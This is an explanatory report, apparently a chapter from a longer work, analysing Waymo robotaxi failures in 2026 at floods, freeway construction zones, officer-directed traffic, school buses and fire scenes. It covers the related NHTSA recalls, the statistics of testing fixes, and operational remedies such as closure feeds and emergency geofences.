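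The last resort is to pause the fleet, which takes time too. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If a city's depots can take in ten cars a minute, 800 cars need 80 minutes to return. A company that waits for the first flooded street before pausing will still have many cars on the road during the flood.

### The flood recall of 2026

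On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The filing does not name the city, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the car away, and that nobody was hurt.

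The car detected the water, which satisfied the first of the three claims that a safety case makes about leaving the domain, but it failed to respond properly. A better sensor would not necessarily have helped. The filing likewise defines the defect as a car that may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

The filing leaves the field for the cause blank, but software might slow down for water without stopping because most water on a road is a puddle. Let p be the probability that the water ahead is too deep, and suppose that driving into deep water is k times as harmful as stopping for a puddle. Stopping is the better choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 1,000, the car should stop at a probability of about 0.1 percent. A needless stop does more harm on a fast road, where a stopped car might be hit from behind.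 If that reduces k to 50, the car should keep going until the probability reaches about 2 percent. If a designer overestimates the danger of stopping, the car may slow down but still drive into deep water.

Waymo changed its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 automated driving systems that the company used for driverless operation, which were of the fifth and sixth generations. The interim remedy narrowed the domain but did not fix the software defect. In the filing's terms, Waymo modified the "approved scope of operation" through weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could apply the remedy to every car at once, without letters to owners or visits to dealers.

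The restriction was a sensible first step because it took effect within hours, while new software needs testing. But it only keeps cars away from floods, and a car that reached deep water anyway could still make the original mistake. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

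Waymo also stopped all operations in San Antonio while it reviewed how it monitors floods, according to Traffic Technology Today. By mid-May its cars were back on the city's roads, but without passengers.

### Atlanta, a month later

TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that on May 20, storms flooded streets and part of a downtown highway in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of the car in water almost up to its headlights. According to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026), Waymo later recovered the car, and the storm held up at least one other Waymo.

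Every car in the recall had received the interim remedy a month earlier, but it is unclear whether the Atlanta road was one of the higher-speed roads that the remedy covered. Another car ended up in deep water there because the forecasts, live readings and maps had not kept it away and it did not stop in time.

Waymo then stopped service over a much larger area. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists the cities as Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. In Texas, the company suspended service based on the forecast alone. On May 21 it was still working on further software changes for flooded roads, and it is unclear whether it had finished the final remedy when floods reached San Francisco in November.

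### San Francisco, November 18, 2026

A line of storms crossed the Bay Area on the morning of November 18. Around 10:20 am, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

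The car made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. The decision to stop was probably right in itself, because the car faced moving water of unknown depth and nobody on board could judge it. But it stopped in a bad place and stayed there, which shifted the risk to other people. A human driver might have seen other cars getting through the deeper water alongside and driven on. According to Waymo's 2025 account of its winter work, its software also uses the behavior of other road users, but on Oak Street that was not enough to get the car moving.

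In principle, a car could estimate the depth of floodwater from its map. Still water is level, so if the map records the height of the dry pavement, the car can subtract the height of the lowest point ahead from the height at the water's edge. This would work at a flooded underpass if the map were accurate and the road undamaged, but not on Oak Street, where water was rising from below and running along the street.

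Another passenger spent an hour and a half on a Waymo trip of about three miles between North Beach and Mission Bay, and reported that the car pulled over about ten times. Each stop may have been a correct minimal risk condition, but together they left him stuck in a storm, and he could no longer reach the company's support staff. On Fell Street, three specialists took half an hour to move one car into the right lane, according to a Chronicle report relayed by Slashdot.

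Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), a local account, reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its operations before stopping them entirely. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives the same account. The notice in the app appeared shortly after 11 am, about 40 minutes after the scene on Oak Street. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms the suspension, and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several of the cars caused traffic jams.

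Running fewer cars reduces the number that can get stuck, but each remaining car is as likely to meet a flood as before. The important decision was when to stop the fleet completely, and a general forecast of heavy rain is not enough to make it. The city's human drivers also had trouble, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at 10:35 am. Water near Harrison Street reached about three feet.

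Four days later, Waymo acted much earlier, announcing on a Sunday that it would pause its whole Bay Area service from 4 am on Monday, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. The company cited forecasts of severe rain, official safety advisories and king tides, the year's highest tides, which were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. The mayor had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

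Pausing service early is the most reliable way to enforce a weather limit, because no car has to recognize a flood. However, it also stops service on days when the streets do not flood. If one flood forecast in three led to serious flooding, a company that always paused would lose two ordinary days of service for every dangerous day it avoided. That is reasonable for a taxi service that competes with buses and human drivers, but it would be much harder to accept if a city had come to depend on the cars.

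### Adding snow

In most of its main cities, Waymo can pause service when it snows because snow is rare there. A company that did the same in Denver would close for much of the winter, so a service there has to include snow in its domain. Waymo described its four-step method for doing this in October 2025.

The first step is to define what "snow" includes. Waymo distinguishes light dustings, tire tracks, slush, plowed roads, icy streets and complete whiteouts, and it also counts roadside snowbanks. A dusting can hide the lane markings while leaving good grip, and a plowed street may have good grip but a lane blocked by a snowbank. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

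The second step is to design a single version of the software for all cities, rather than a separate one for winter. When the software detects lower traction, it reduces speed and brakes and accelerates more gently. The third step is to validate the software on public roads, on closed courses where engineers can make the car lose grip on ice, and in simulation. Waymo also simulates rare events, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. The last step is to open the service with rules about the local conditions in which the cars will run. Waymo therefore expects to keep some winter weather outside the domain even after adding snow.

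The method is sound in outline, but the mileage is small for the claim it has to support. If "tens of thousands of miles" means 50,000, and the cars had no injury crashes, the 95 percent upper bound on their injury crash rate is 3 in 50,000 miles, or about one per 17,000. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about one per 265,000 miles. Showing that the cars match that rate from mileage alone would take about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash, and more if each kind of winter road had to be tested separately. Miles driven with a specialist in the driver's seat are also weaker evidence. Closed-course tests and simulation can make up for some of the missing miles.

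Waymo named Detroit, Denver and Washington as the snowy cities where its operations were growing. In Denver, the winter now beginning is the first without specialists on board. Waymo could protect its riders by parking its cars on the worst days, but it would then gather the fewest miles in the conditions where it has the least evidence.

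## Construction zones and closed lanes

A company can park its fleet during a snowstorm, but it cannot do the same for roadworks, because crews in a large city close lanes almost every night. A closure also breaks none of the limits in the robotaxi's table, even though people are now working on foot in a lane that carried traffic that afternoon.

A map cannot easily show a temporary lane closure. A document Waymo gave California regulators shows its Northern California domain as a shaded area, including an expansion the DMV approved on November 21, 2025. The shading can leave out a whole freeway, but not the right lane between two exits from ten at night until five in the morning. A company could redraw the map for every closure if it knew about each one in time, but otherwise the car has to detect from the street that the map is wrong.

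### Reading a closure

American road crews set out a freeway closure in a fairly standard order. Warning signs come first, followed by an arrow board with flashing lights and then a taper, a slanting line of cones or drums that gradually closes the lane. The closed lane begins after the taper, with an empty buffer before the workers and machines. On fast roads, the taper's usual length in feet is the lane width in feet multiplied by the speed in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph therefore needs a taper of 780 feet, or about 240 m. The cones can stand 65 feet apart in the taper and 130 feet apart along the closed lane.

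People see a line of cones as a wall, even when the cones are 130 feet (about 40 m) apart, which is more than eight car lengths. Software that detects each cone correctly and plans a path around it could drive through a gap without touching anything. To stay out, the software has to group the cones into a line and infer that the area behind the line is closed. At 65 mph the car passes a cone every 1.4 seconds, and a truck ahead may hide all but one or two.

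Every cue also has a harmless version that the software has to ignore, or the car would brake for nothing.

| Cue | Harmless version | What the cue conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-closure sign | A sign left at the roadside after the work ended | The stored map, where the ramp is open |
| Arrow board | One on a truck moving with the traffic | The map's record of the lane |
| Line of cones | Cones stored on the shoulder, or one blown into a lane | Painted lines that run straight on |
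| Workers on foot | A driver changing a tire on the shoulder | Training data in which freeways have almost no pedestrians |

Driving habits that work well elsewhere make the problem worse. Following the car ahead is usually safe, but in a construction zone that vehicle may be a works truck that is supposed to enter the closure. Moving toward open space is also usually safe, but at a busy merge the closed lane is the emptiest part of the road.

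### Phoenix and the Bay Area, spring 2026

Both habits are relevant to Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026. The fullest account is Waymo's own, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. The filing describes these zones as "pre-planned", so the closures had been scheduled before the cars set out.

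Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six entries on April 20, the day the flood swept away the empty car in San Antonio. It restricted freeway driving until the company changed its operations, partly to improve its awareness of closures.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were driving beside closed lanes when they went between the cones and into active construction. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that cars in these incidents passed flashing lights, signs and cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). The cars did not stop once inside. NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let a vehicle enter a closed zone and continue driving.

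The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo told FOX Business that it expected to resume the routes soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later.

Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system and able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo's report to NHTSA is dated June 12. In the version that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo described the remedy in general terms and promised an update, which it provided in an amended report on July 2. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

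The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Slowing down is the most robust of these measures, because it limits the harm after the others have failed. On dry asphalt, a car needs about 54 m to brake to a stop from 65 mph and 8 m from 25 mph. Slowing for a false alarm delays the car by only seconds, though the slower car is a hazard to traffic behind it. But the car will slow only if its software detects at least a possible construction zone.

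### Two causes in one decision

Waymo's report to NHTSA attributes the entries to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, not recognizing the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in judgment and the second a fault in perception, and they can combine in a single decision.

Suppose the software treats entering a closed lane as 50 times as bad as the hazard it is trying to avoid, such as a car squeezing in at a merge. As in the floodwater example, it will enter the lane whenever it estimates the probability of a closure at below about 2 percent. Raising the weight to 500 lowers the threshold to 0.2 percent, but the car will still go in if a truck hides most of the cones and the software estimates the probability at 0.1 percent. If the weight is too low, the car will cross the cones to get away from the merge even when the software recognizes the closure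 perfectly.

The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs these risks, but the example shows why changing the priorities can fix the recorded cases and not others. The "and/or" in the filing also leaves unclear how many of the seven Bay Area cars had recognized the closure. Changing the priorities would have done very little if none had, whereas the priorities were the main problem if six had.

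### October and November 2026

Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the fall. The new recall documents list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 6, after the first eight incidents, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the passages quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The three cars on November 9 entered lanes that crews had marked with cones.

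*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways on November 11, after these entries and a separate incident at a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, citing encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

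Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that put the number at 3,871, but that was the size of the June recall, which left out the sixth generation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy. The cars will stay off freeways until a remedy is ready.

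| Entries in 2026 | Cars | Waymo's response | Time to the next listed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | 6 | Temporary freeway limits, better tracking of closures | 29 days after April 19 |
| Bay Area, May 18 | 7 | Freeway pause, recall 26E035, new software | At least 14 weeks after the return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 3 days |
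| November 9 | 3 | All freeway driving stopped, recall 26E086 | Cars off freeways |

### Why the June fix did not hold

Waymo has not published an explanation, but the 24 entries narrow the possibilities a little. Thirteen occurred in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The similar rates suggest that the June software had not solved the problem. They are not strictly comparable, though, because Waymo limited its freeway driving for part of the spring and has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period.

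The absence of entries in the 98 days between June 25 and October 1 is harder to explain. At a rate of eight entries in 37 days, that period would have produced about 21, and the chance of none would be less than one in a billion. Entries cluster, so this overstates how unlikely the gap was. But even if the eight came from only three separate closures, the chance of no entries would be about one in 3,000.

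Either the driving or the way entries were counted therefore changed between summer and fall. Waymo only "began to resume" freeway driving in June, so its cars may have passed few closures at first. A later software release may have weakened the fix. Crews may have used layouts in October that the cars had not met before. Or the count in the recall documents may start on October 1 and omit any earlier entries. That would be the most worrying explanation, because the fix might never have worked.

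In Waymo's recall over school buses, too, engineers corrected behavior they had observed, and cars later made much the same mistake. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. Claims Journal reports that the agency has opened a query into the remedy, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, and that most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed the remedy.

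### Evidence that could have exposed the weakness

The obvious first test of a fix is to replay the recorded failures with the new software. In June, Waymo had 13 entries to replay. Passing all 13 would rule out only failure rates above about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Twelve of the entries happened on two days, and the other happened on a third. If each day involved a single layout, the replay would test only three cases, and passing all three would still allow a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

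A more informative test would use closures that the engineers had not studied. Test cars with specialists on board can drive past real closures every night while the software records what it would have done. If the June software had failed as often as the cars did in October, a test with as many closures as the whole fleet passes in two weeks would have had a 95 percent chance of producing at least one entry into a closure. Waymo returned its first cars to freeways nine days after the first update, though it may have begun testing well before the update.

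This test also has a weakness. If there really were no entries in the summer, test cars in June would probably have found nothing, however long they drove. Only a deliberate search for unfamiliar layouts could then have found the fault. Engineers could have built closures on a test track with wide gaps between the cones, a truck blocking the view and a crowded merge alongside, then varied one feature at a time until a car drove through.

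Waymo could also have caught the failure sooner after launch. UL's safety performance indicators suit this case because entry into a closed lane is easy to define. If the safety case had claimed that cars would enter closed lanes no more than once a quarter, the second entry in October would have disproved the claim. Waymo might then have left the freeways weeks before the state ordered it to.

Better evidence would also include the number of closures the cars passed. Eleven entries in 40 days are alarming if the cars passed 500 closures and much less so if they passed 50,000, though there were workers behind the cones either way. If Waymo published the number of closures its cars passed correctly, a regulator could judge a fix by the failure rate after it instead of waiting for the next entry.

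### Training data from work zones

Engineers can also collect images of construction zones specifically, since ordinary driving contains so few. How they split those images into training and test sets determines what the test score means. Suppose a dataset has 40 images of each of 500 sites, and the engineers set aside a random fifth of the images for testing. Practically every site will then appear in both sets. The model will be tested on cones and barriers it has already seen in training images taken a few meters away, so it will score well even if it would do poorly at new sites.

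Holding out a fifth of the sites instead tests whether the model can interpret a closure that was not in its training data, and the score will almost certainly be lower. Holding out a whole city is stricter still, and closer to the problem a company faces when it launches in a new place. The test should count how often the planned path enters the closed lane, because the car could still drive between the cones even if the model detects 99 percent of them.

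### Digital closure feeds

The Phoenix closures were scheduled in advance, so the easiest remedy was to tell the operator about them. Road agencies increasingly publish their closures as data, with the location, the lanes affected and the start and end times. The US Department of Transportation has supported a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, so that a company does not need different software for each state. A robotaxi operator can load the feed every few minutes and route its cars around the closed ramps.

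A feed of lane closures prevents a smaller share of errors than the share of closures it lists, because the unlisted ones are likely to be emergency repairs with fewer signs. Suppose a region has 200 closures a night, a feed lists 180 of them, and the fleet passes each closure once. If cars relying on their sensors alone misread one listed closure in 500 and one unlisted closure in 100, they would enter closed lanes 0.36 times a night at the listed closures and 0.2 times at the unlisted ones. If the feed prevented every error at the listed closures, the total would fall from 0.56 to 0.2, a reduction of 64 percent, although the feed covers 90 percent of closures. The cars would still enter a closed lane once every five days on average.

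Crews also depart from their schedules, for example by starting an hour early or closing the left lane instead of the right. The safest rule is for a car to treat a lane as closed if either the feed or its own sensors indicate that it is. Under this rule, a car takes an unnecessary detour when a crew cancels its work because of rain.

The cars could supply much of the missing information themselves. Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days, with five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. If the first entry each day had closed that stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet until a person had checked it, up to 12 of those 15 might not have happened. The number would be lower if the cars entered at different places or within minutes of each other, and Waymo's June filing gives neither times nor exact locations. Waymo's cars already share weather readings across a city,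 so sharing suspected closures would need little new technology, though it would not protect workers from the first car to enter.

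## Emergency scenes and human-directed traffic

Road crews leave their cones in place for hours, so one car can warn the rest of the fleet about them. An officer who steps into a junction and starts waving drivers through a red light gives no such notice, and her instructions may change every minute. American traffic law ranks those instructions above signals, signs and lane markings, so a robotaxi has to set aside rules it follows everywhere else. That takes five steps:

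1. Detect that a person, rather than the signal, is controlling the traffic.
2. Decide whether that person has the authority to do so.
3. Read the gesture and work out which driver the person is addressing.
4. Put the instruction above the traffic light, the map and any conflicting rule in the software.
5. Keep to the instruction until the person replaces it, even if a passing bus hides her.

If each step works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the car gets all five right in about 95 percent of scenes (0.99^5). A fleet that met 1,000 such scenes a month would mishandle about 49. At 99.9 percent per step, it would mishandle about five. In practice failures aren't independent, since darkness and rain make most of the steps harder at once, but a car that reads gestures very well can still fail at a junction because it gets another step wrong.

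### Authority and gestures

Police officers, firefighters, construction flaggers and school crossing guards can all direct traffic, and they dress differently. After a crash, a passer-by may do it until the police arrive. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light. A sensible rule would let the car stop for almost anyone who signals it to, because a needless stop usually causes only a delay. The car would pass a red light only on good evidence that the person is an official, such as a uniform with a patrol car nearby. Pranksters could use this rule to hold up a robotaxi, but they can already do that by standing in front of it.

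Software can read a gesture by locating the person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in successive camera images and classifying how they move. It needs about a second of video, because a raised palm that means "stop" can look the same in a single image as one moment of a beckoning wave. It also has to work out whom the gesture is for. From where an officer stands 30 m away, drivers in lanes 3.5 m apart are less than 7 degrees apart, and she may be holding back one lane while waving the next one forward. Human drivers work this out from where she is looking and what the cars around them do.

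Recognizing an officer's hand signals doesn't help if the software still gives the traffic light priority. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a Bay Area video of a Waymo entering a junction on a green turn light while police officers appear to be directing traffic by hand. The car moves slowly toward oncoming vehicles until an officer approaches it, and then it reverses. The video doesn't show whether the software missed the officers or detected them and followed the light anyway, and the two faults need different repairs.

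### When the car loses sight of the officer

On November 19, 2026, alongside its recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed another concerning the fifth step, which also covered 4,488 vehicles. A car that had stopped for an officer's hand signals could then enter the junction without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of NHTSA's notice. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

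An older crash also happened after a car had yielded correctly. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal filing, describes a Waymo that stopped at a San Francisco junction in November 2024 for a traffic control officer in the crosswalk. While the light was still red, the car reversed about one car length and collided with a pickup truck. The report lists no injuries.

Ordinary tracking software can cause a car to lose a police officer's instruction. The software keeps a list of the people and vehicles around the car and deletes an entry when the sensors haven't detected that object for a while. If the officer's instruction is stored as part of her entry, it is deleted too, and the car goes back to obeying the traffic light. Storing the instruction separately avoids this, but the designers then have to decide how long it should last.

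An automated car should follow an officer's instruction to stop until it detects a new one, but it should treat permission to go as lapsed as soon as the officer is out of view, unless it is already in the junction and needs to clear it. Suppose an officer works at a junction for half an hour on average and changes which street may go about once a minute. If a bus hides her for ten seconds, the chance that she has left is 1 − e^(−10/1800), or about 0.6 percent, while the chance that she has changed her instruction is 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 15 percent. If she has changed it, a car that keeps waiting loses a few seconds, but a car that acts on the old permission to go may drive into traffic that she has just released.

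The cautious rule needs a condition for ending the wait. Otherwise, if an officer leaves while a bus blocks the car's view of her, the car would stay stuck. After a minute with nobody in the junction and other traffic obeying the signal, the car could ask a remote adviser whether to go.

Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, 13 days before filing. The recall covers software older than the September 17 release. If that release contained the fix, as the cutoff implies, it took 50 days to reach every car. The year before, Waymo installed its school bus fix across the fleet in 12 days.

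### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop arm, much as they must for an officer's raised hand, but the bus's signal is easy to interpret. The lights and arm look the same every time, the law specifies what they mean, and the requirement to stop lasts until the bus driver withdraws the signal. If software struggles to obey this signal, unclear gestures are not the only reason it has trouble with human-directed traffic.

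In its filing with NHTSA for recall 25E084, Waymo traced the defect to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. The feature already existed, but the problem began with a release on August 20, 2025, that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software could presumably mistake a bus that was still loading children for one that was trying to leave.

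The first known case came on September 22, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events. They installed an urgent fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The company, which knew of no collisions, decided on a recall on December 2.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses. According to the district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them happened after Waymo gave assurances in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and "while the student was still in the road". Since the rollout continued until November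 17, some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet. If so, Waymo gave its assurance too early, and the district could not have known which cars were still unsafe.

Other evidence suggests that the fix addressed only part of the problem. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes an Austin official who counted 20 citations there by December 1, and reports at least six similar cases in Atlanta. Waymo's recall filing, dated December 10, links only 12 citations to the defect, so by the company's own accounting at least eight of the Austin citations had some other cause. The case that prompted NHTSA's investigation involved a less common approach, in which a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it.

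NHTSA opened its query into the fix on November 6, 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Any violation after the fix shows that it was incomplete. Most of the violations came after it, but that period lasted nearly a year, compared with about two months before the fix, so the monthly rate may still have fallen. For example, if there had been 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. As with closed lanes, the agency needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

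When he announced the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's broader record by saying that it has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure comes from ordinary driving, where children rarely step out from behind a bus. A comparison with how often human drivers pass stopped buses would be more relevant, and Waymo's Safety Board reviewed such rates before deciding on the recall.

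### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, police control traffic without hand gestures. Hogan explains that one or more California Highway Patrol cars join a freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This empties the road ahead so crews can clear debris or a crash. He has seen a trooper hold back six lanes with one car.

A rolling roadblock depends on every driver staying behind the patrol cars. Suppose officers lead traffic at 20 mph toward debris two miles ahead, while the last vehicles in front of them continue at 65 mph. Those vehicles pass the debris after 1.8 minutes and the slow traffic arrives after six, so the crew has just over four minutes on an empty road. A robotaxi that passes the patrol cars halfway there and speeds up to 65 mph reaches the crew about two minutes after they start work.

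In November 2026, officers held traffic on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard to clear debris. In the video that Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo approached the stopped cars, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven on the shoulder. Hogan writes that it tried to "blow right by", which overstates Potter's account. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that no one was hurt.

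The software may have applied a rule that is normally correct. Drivers routinely pass a patrol car that has stopped on the shoulder with its lights flashing, leaving it extra room. But when a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights flashing, nobody may pass. The software has to distinguish the two cases by how the patrol car moves, and give that movement more weight than the open lane beside it.

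Potter dates the incident to Friday, November 6, but *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives Tuesday, November 10, and Rivers puts it one day after the closed-lane entries of November 9. The later date is more likely. In that case, the car almost certainly had the update for manual traffic control, which Waymo had finished installing four days earlier. That update concerned officers at junctions and evidently did not enable the car to interpret a line of patrol cars on a freeway.

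Barmann and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, both attribute the DMV's freeway ban to the traffic break. A DMV spokesman quoted by Rivers instead cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and The Machine Record reports that the department gave both reasons. The traffic break was probably the final trigger, since the vehicles had been entering construction zones since April.

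### Fire scenes

At a fire, much of the danger comes from where automated vehicles drive or stop, rather than from how they interpret gestures. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department logged dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in its crews' way, including cars that drove toward hoses, crossed caution tape or stopped in front of fire engines. That August, a Cruise taxi with a green light collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency and had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. At a city corner, buildings can hide an engine until it is almost in the junction, so its siren may be the only early evidence of its approach. Echoes from the buildings make it hard to tell which street the sound is coming from.

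A fire hose is hard to detect because it lies only a few centimeters high on a dark, wet street full of flashing lights. Driving over one can cut off water to the people inside the building. An automated vehicle also can't rely on stopping, its usual response when it can't interpret a scene, because it can block fire equipment. A street 10 m wide with cars parked along both sides has about 6 m free, and a ladder truck with its stabilizers spread typically takes up about 5 m. If a robotaxi stops beside the parked cars, only about 4 m is left. The robotaxi may have reached a minimal risk condition as SAE International defines it, but firefighters can't raise the ladder until somebody moves the vehicle.

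### Guides, hotlines and emergency geofences

Robotaxi companies write guides for police and fire crews that explain how to reach the company, open the doors and keep a car from moving. These guides are useful at a crash, where a crew has time to deal with the car. A firefighter pulling a hose toward a burning house can't stop to look up a procedure, which may differ between companies.

California now requires companies to answer their emergency telephone lines within 30 seconds, which makes the lines more useful. But the caller still has to describe the car, the agent has to find it, and the car needs somewhere to go.

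Under a California law passed in 2024, an emergency official can use an emergency geofence to keep a company's automated vehicles out of an area without discussing individual cars. The official sends the company an electronic message marking out the area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This requirement took effect on July 1, 2026. At 25 mph a car covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so the cars nearest to a fire may reach it before the company directs them away.

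Someone also has to send the message, and the first officers at a fire have more urgent work. Dispatchers know the address as soon as the call comes in. If their computers sent the boundary automatically, the area could be clear of robotaxis by the time an engine arrived five minutes later. Many calls turn out to be minor, so some detours would be unnecessary, but that is a small drawback.

A car already inside the boundary might drive across the hoses if ordered to leave, so it would be safer to hold it where it is until a person has checked its route. A boundary doesn't help with traffic breaks, because they move along the freeway and may be over in minutes, and because the officer who would have to draw it is driving.

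### Leaving these scenes out of the domain

A company that finds all this too hard could add a row to its table that excludes traffic directed by a person. For school buses, a similar exclusion is feasible. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children commonly travel to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email in which the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Four hours a day on 175 school days is 700 hours, or 8 percent of the year, and a clock is enough to enforce the limit. Axios describes a narrower request, to halt operations only around schools, which would miss most bus stops because they are spread along the whole route. Either limit would also address crashes that don't involve buses, such as one that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, in which a Waymo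 hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

Limits on where and when a car drives cannot keep it away from fires, crashes and police officers. Interstate 280 was inside Waymo's domain until the patrol cars arrived, and the car had no route that avoided them. Excluding emergency scenes from the domain can therefore only govern what the car does once it is at one. The car has to recognize that someone is directing traffic, stay where it is or behind the patrol car, and get help.

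That is easier than full competence. The car still has to detect the scene and hold its position, but a remote adviser can judge who has authority and what the gesture means. In the earlier calculation, the car would then need only the first and last steps to work, and at 99 percent each it would mishandle about 20 scenes in 1,000 instead of 49. The gain disappears if the advisers make mistakes or take too long to answer. The traffic break and the officer hidden from view were failures of these two steps, so the new row would not have prevented them.

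UL's rule on exclusions also applies here, so a company that excludes human-directed traffic has to show that waiting is acceptably safe wherever its cars might do it, including in front of a fire station or on the only open lane past a crash. A useful indicator would be how often police or fire crews had to move or redirect a car, since these crews see failures that the company's own software doesn't register.

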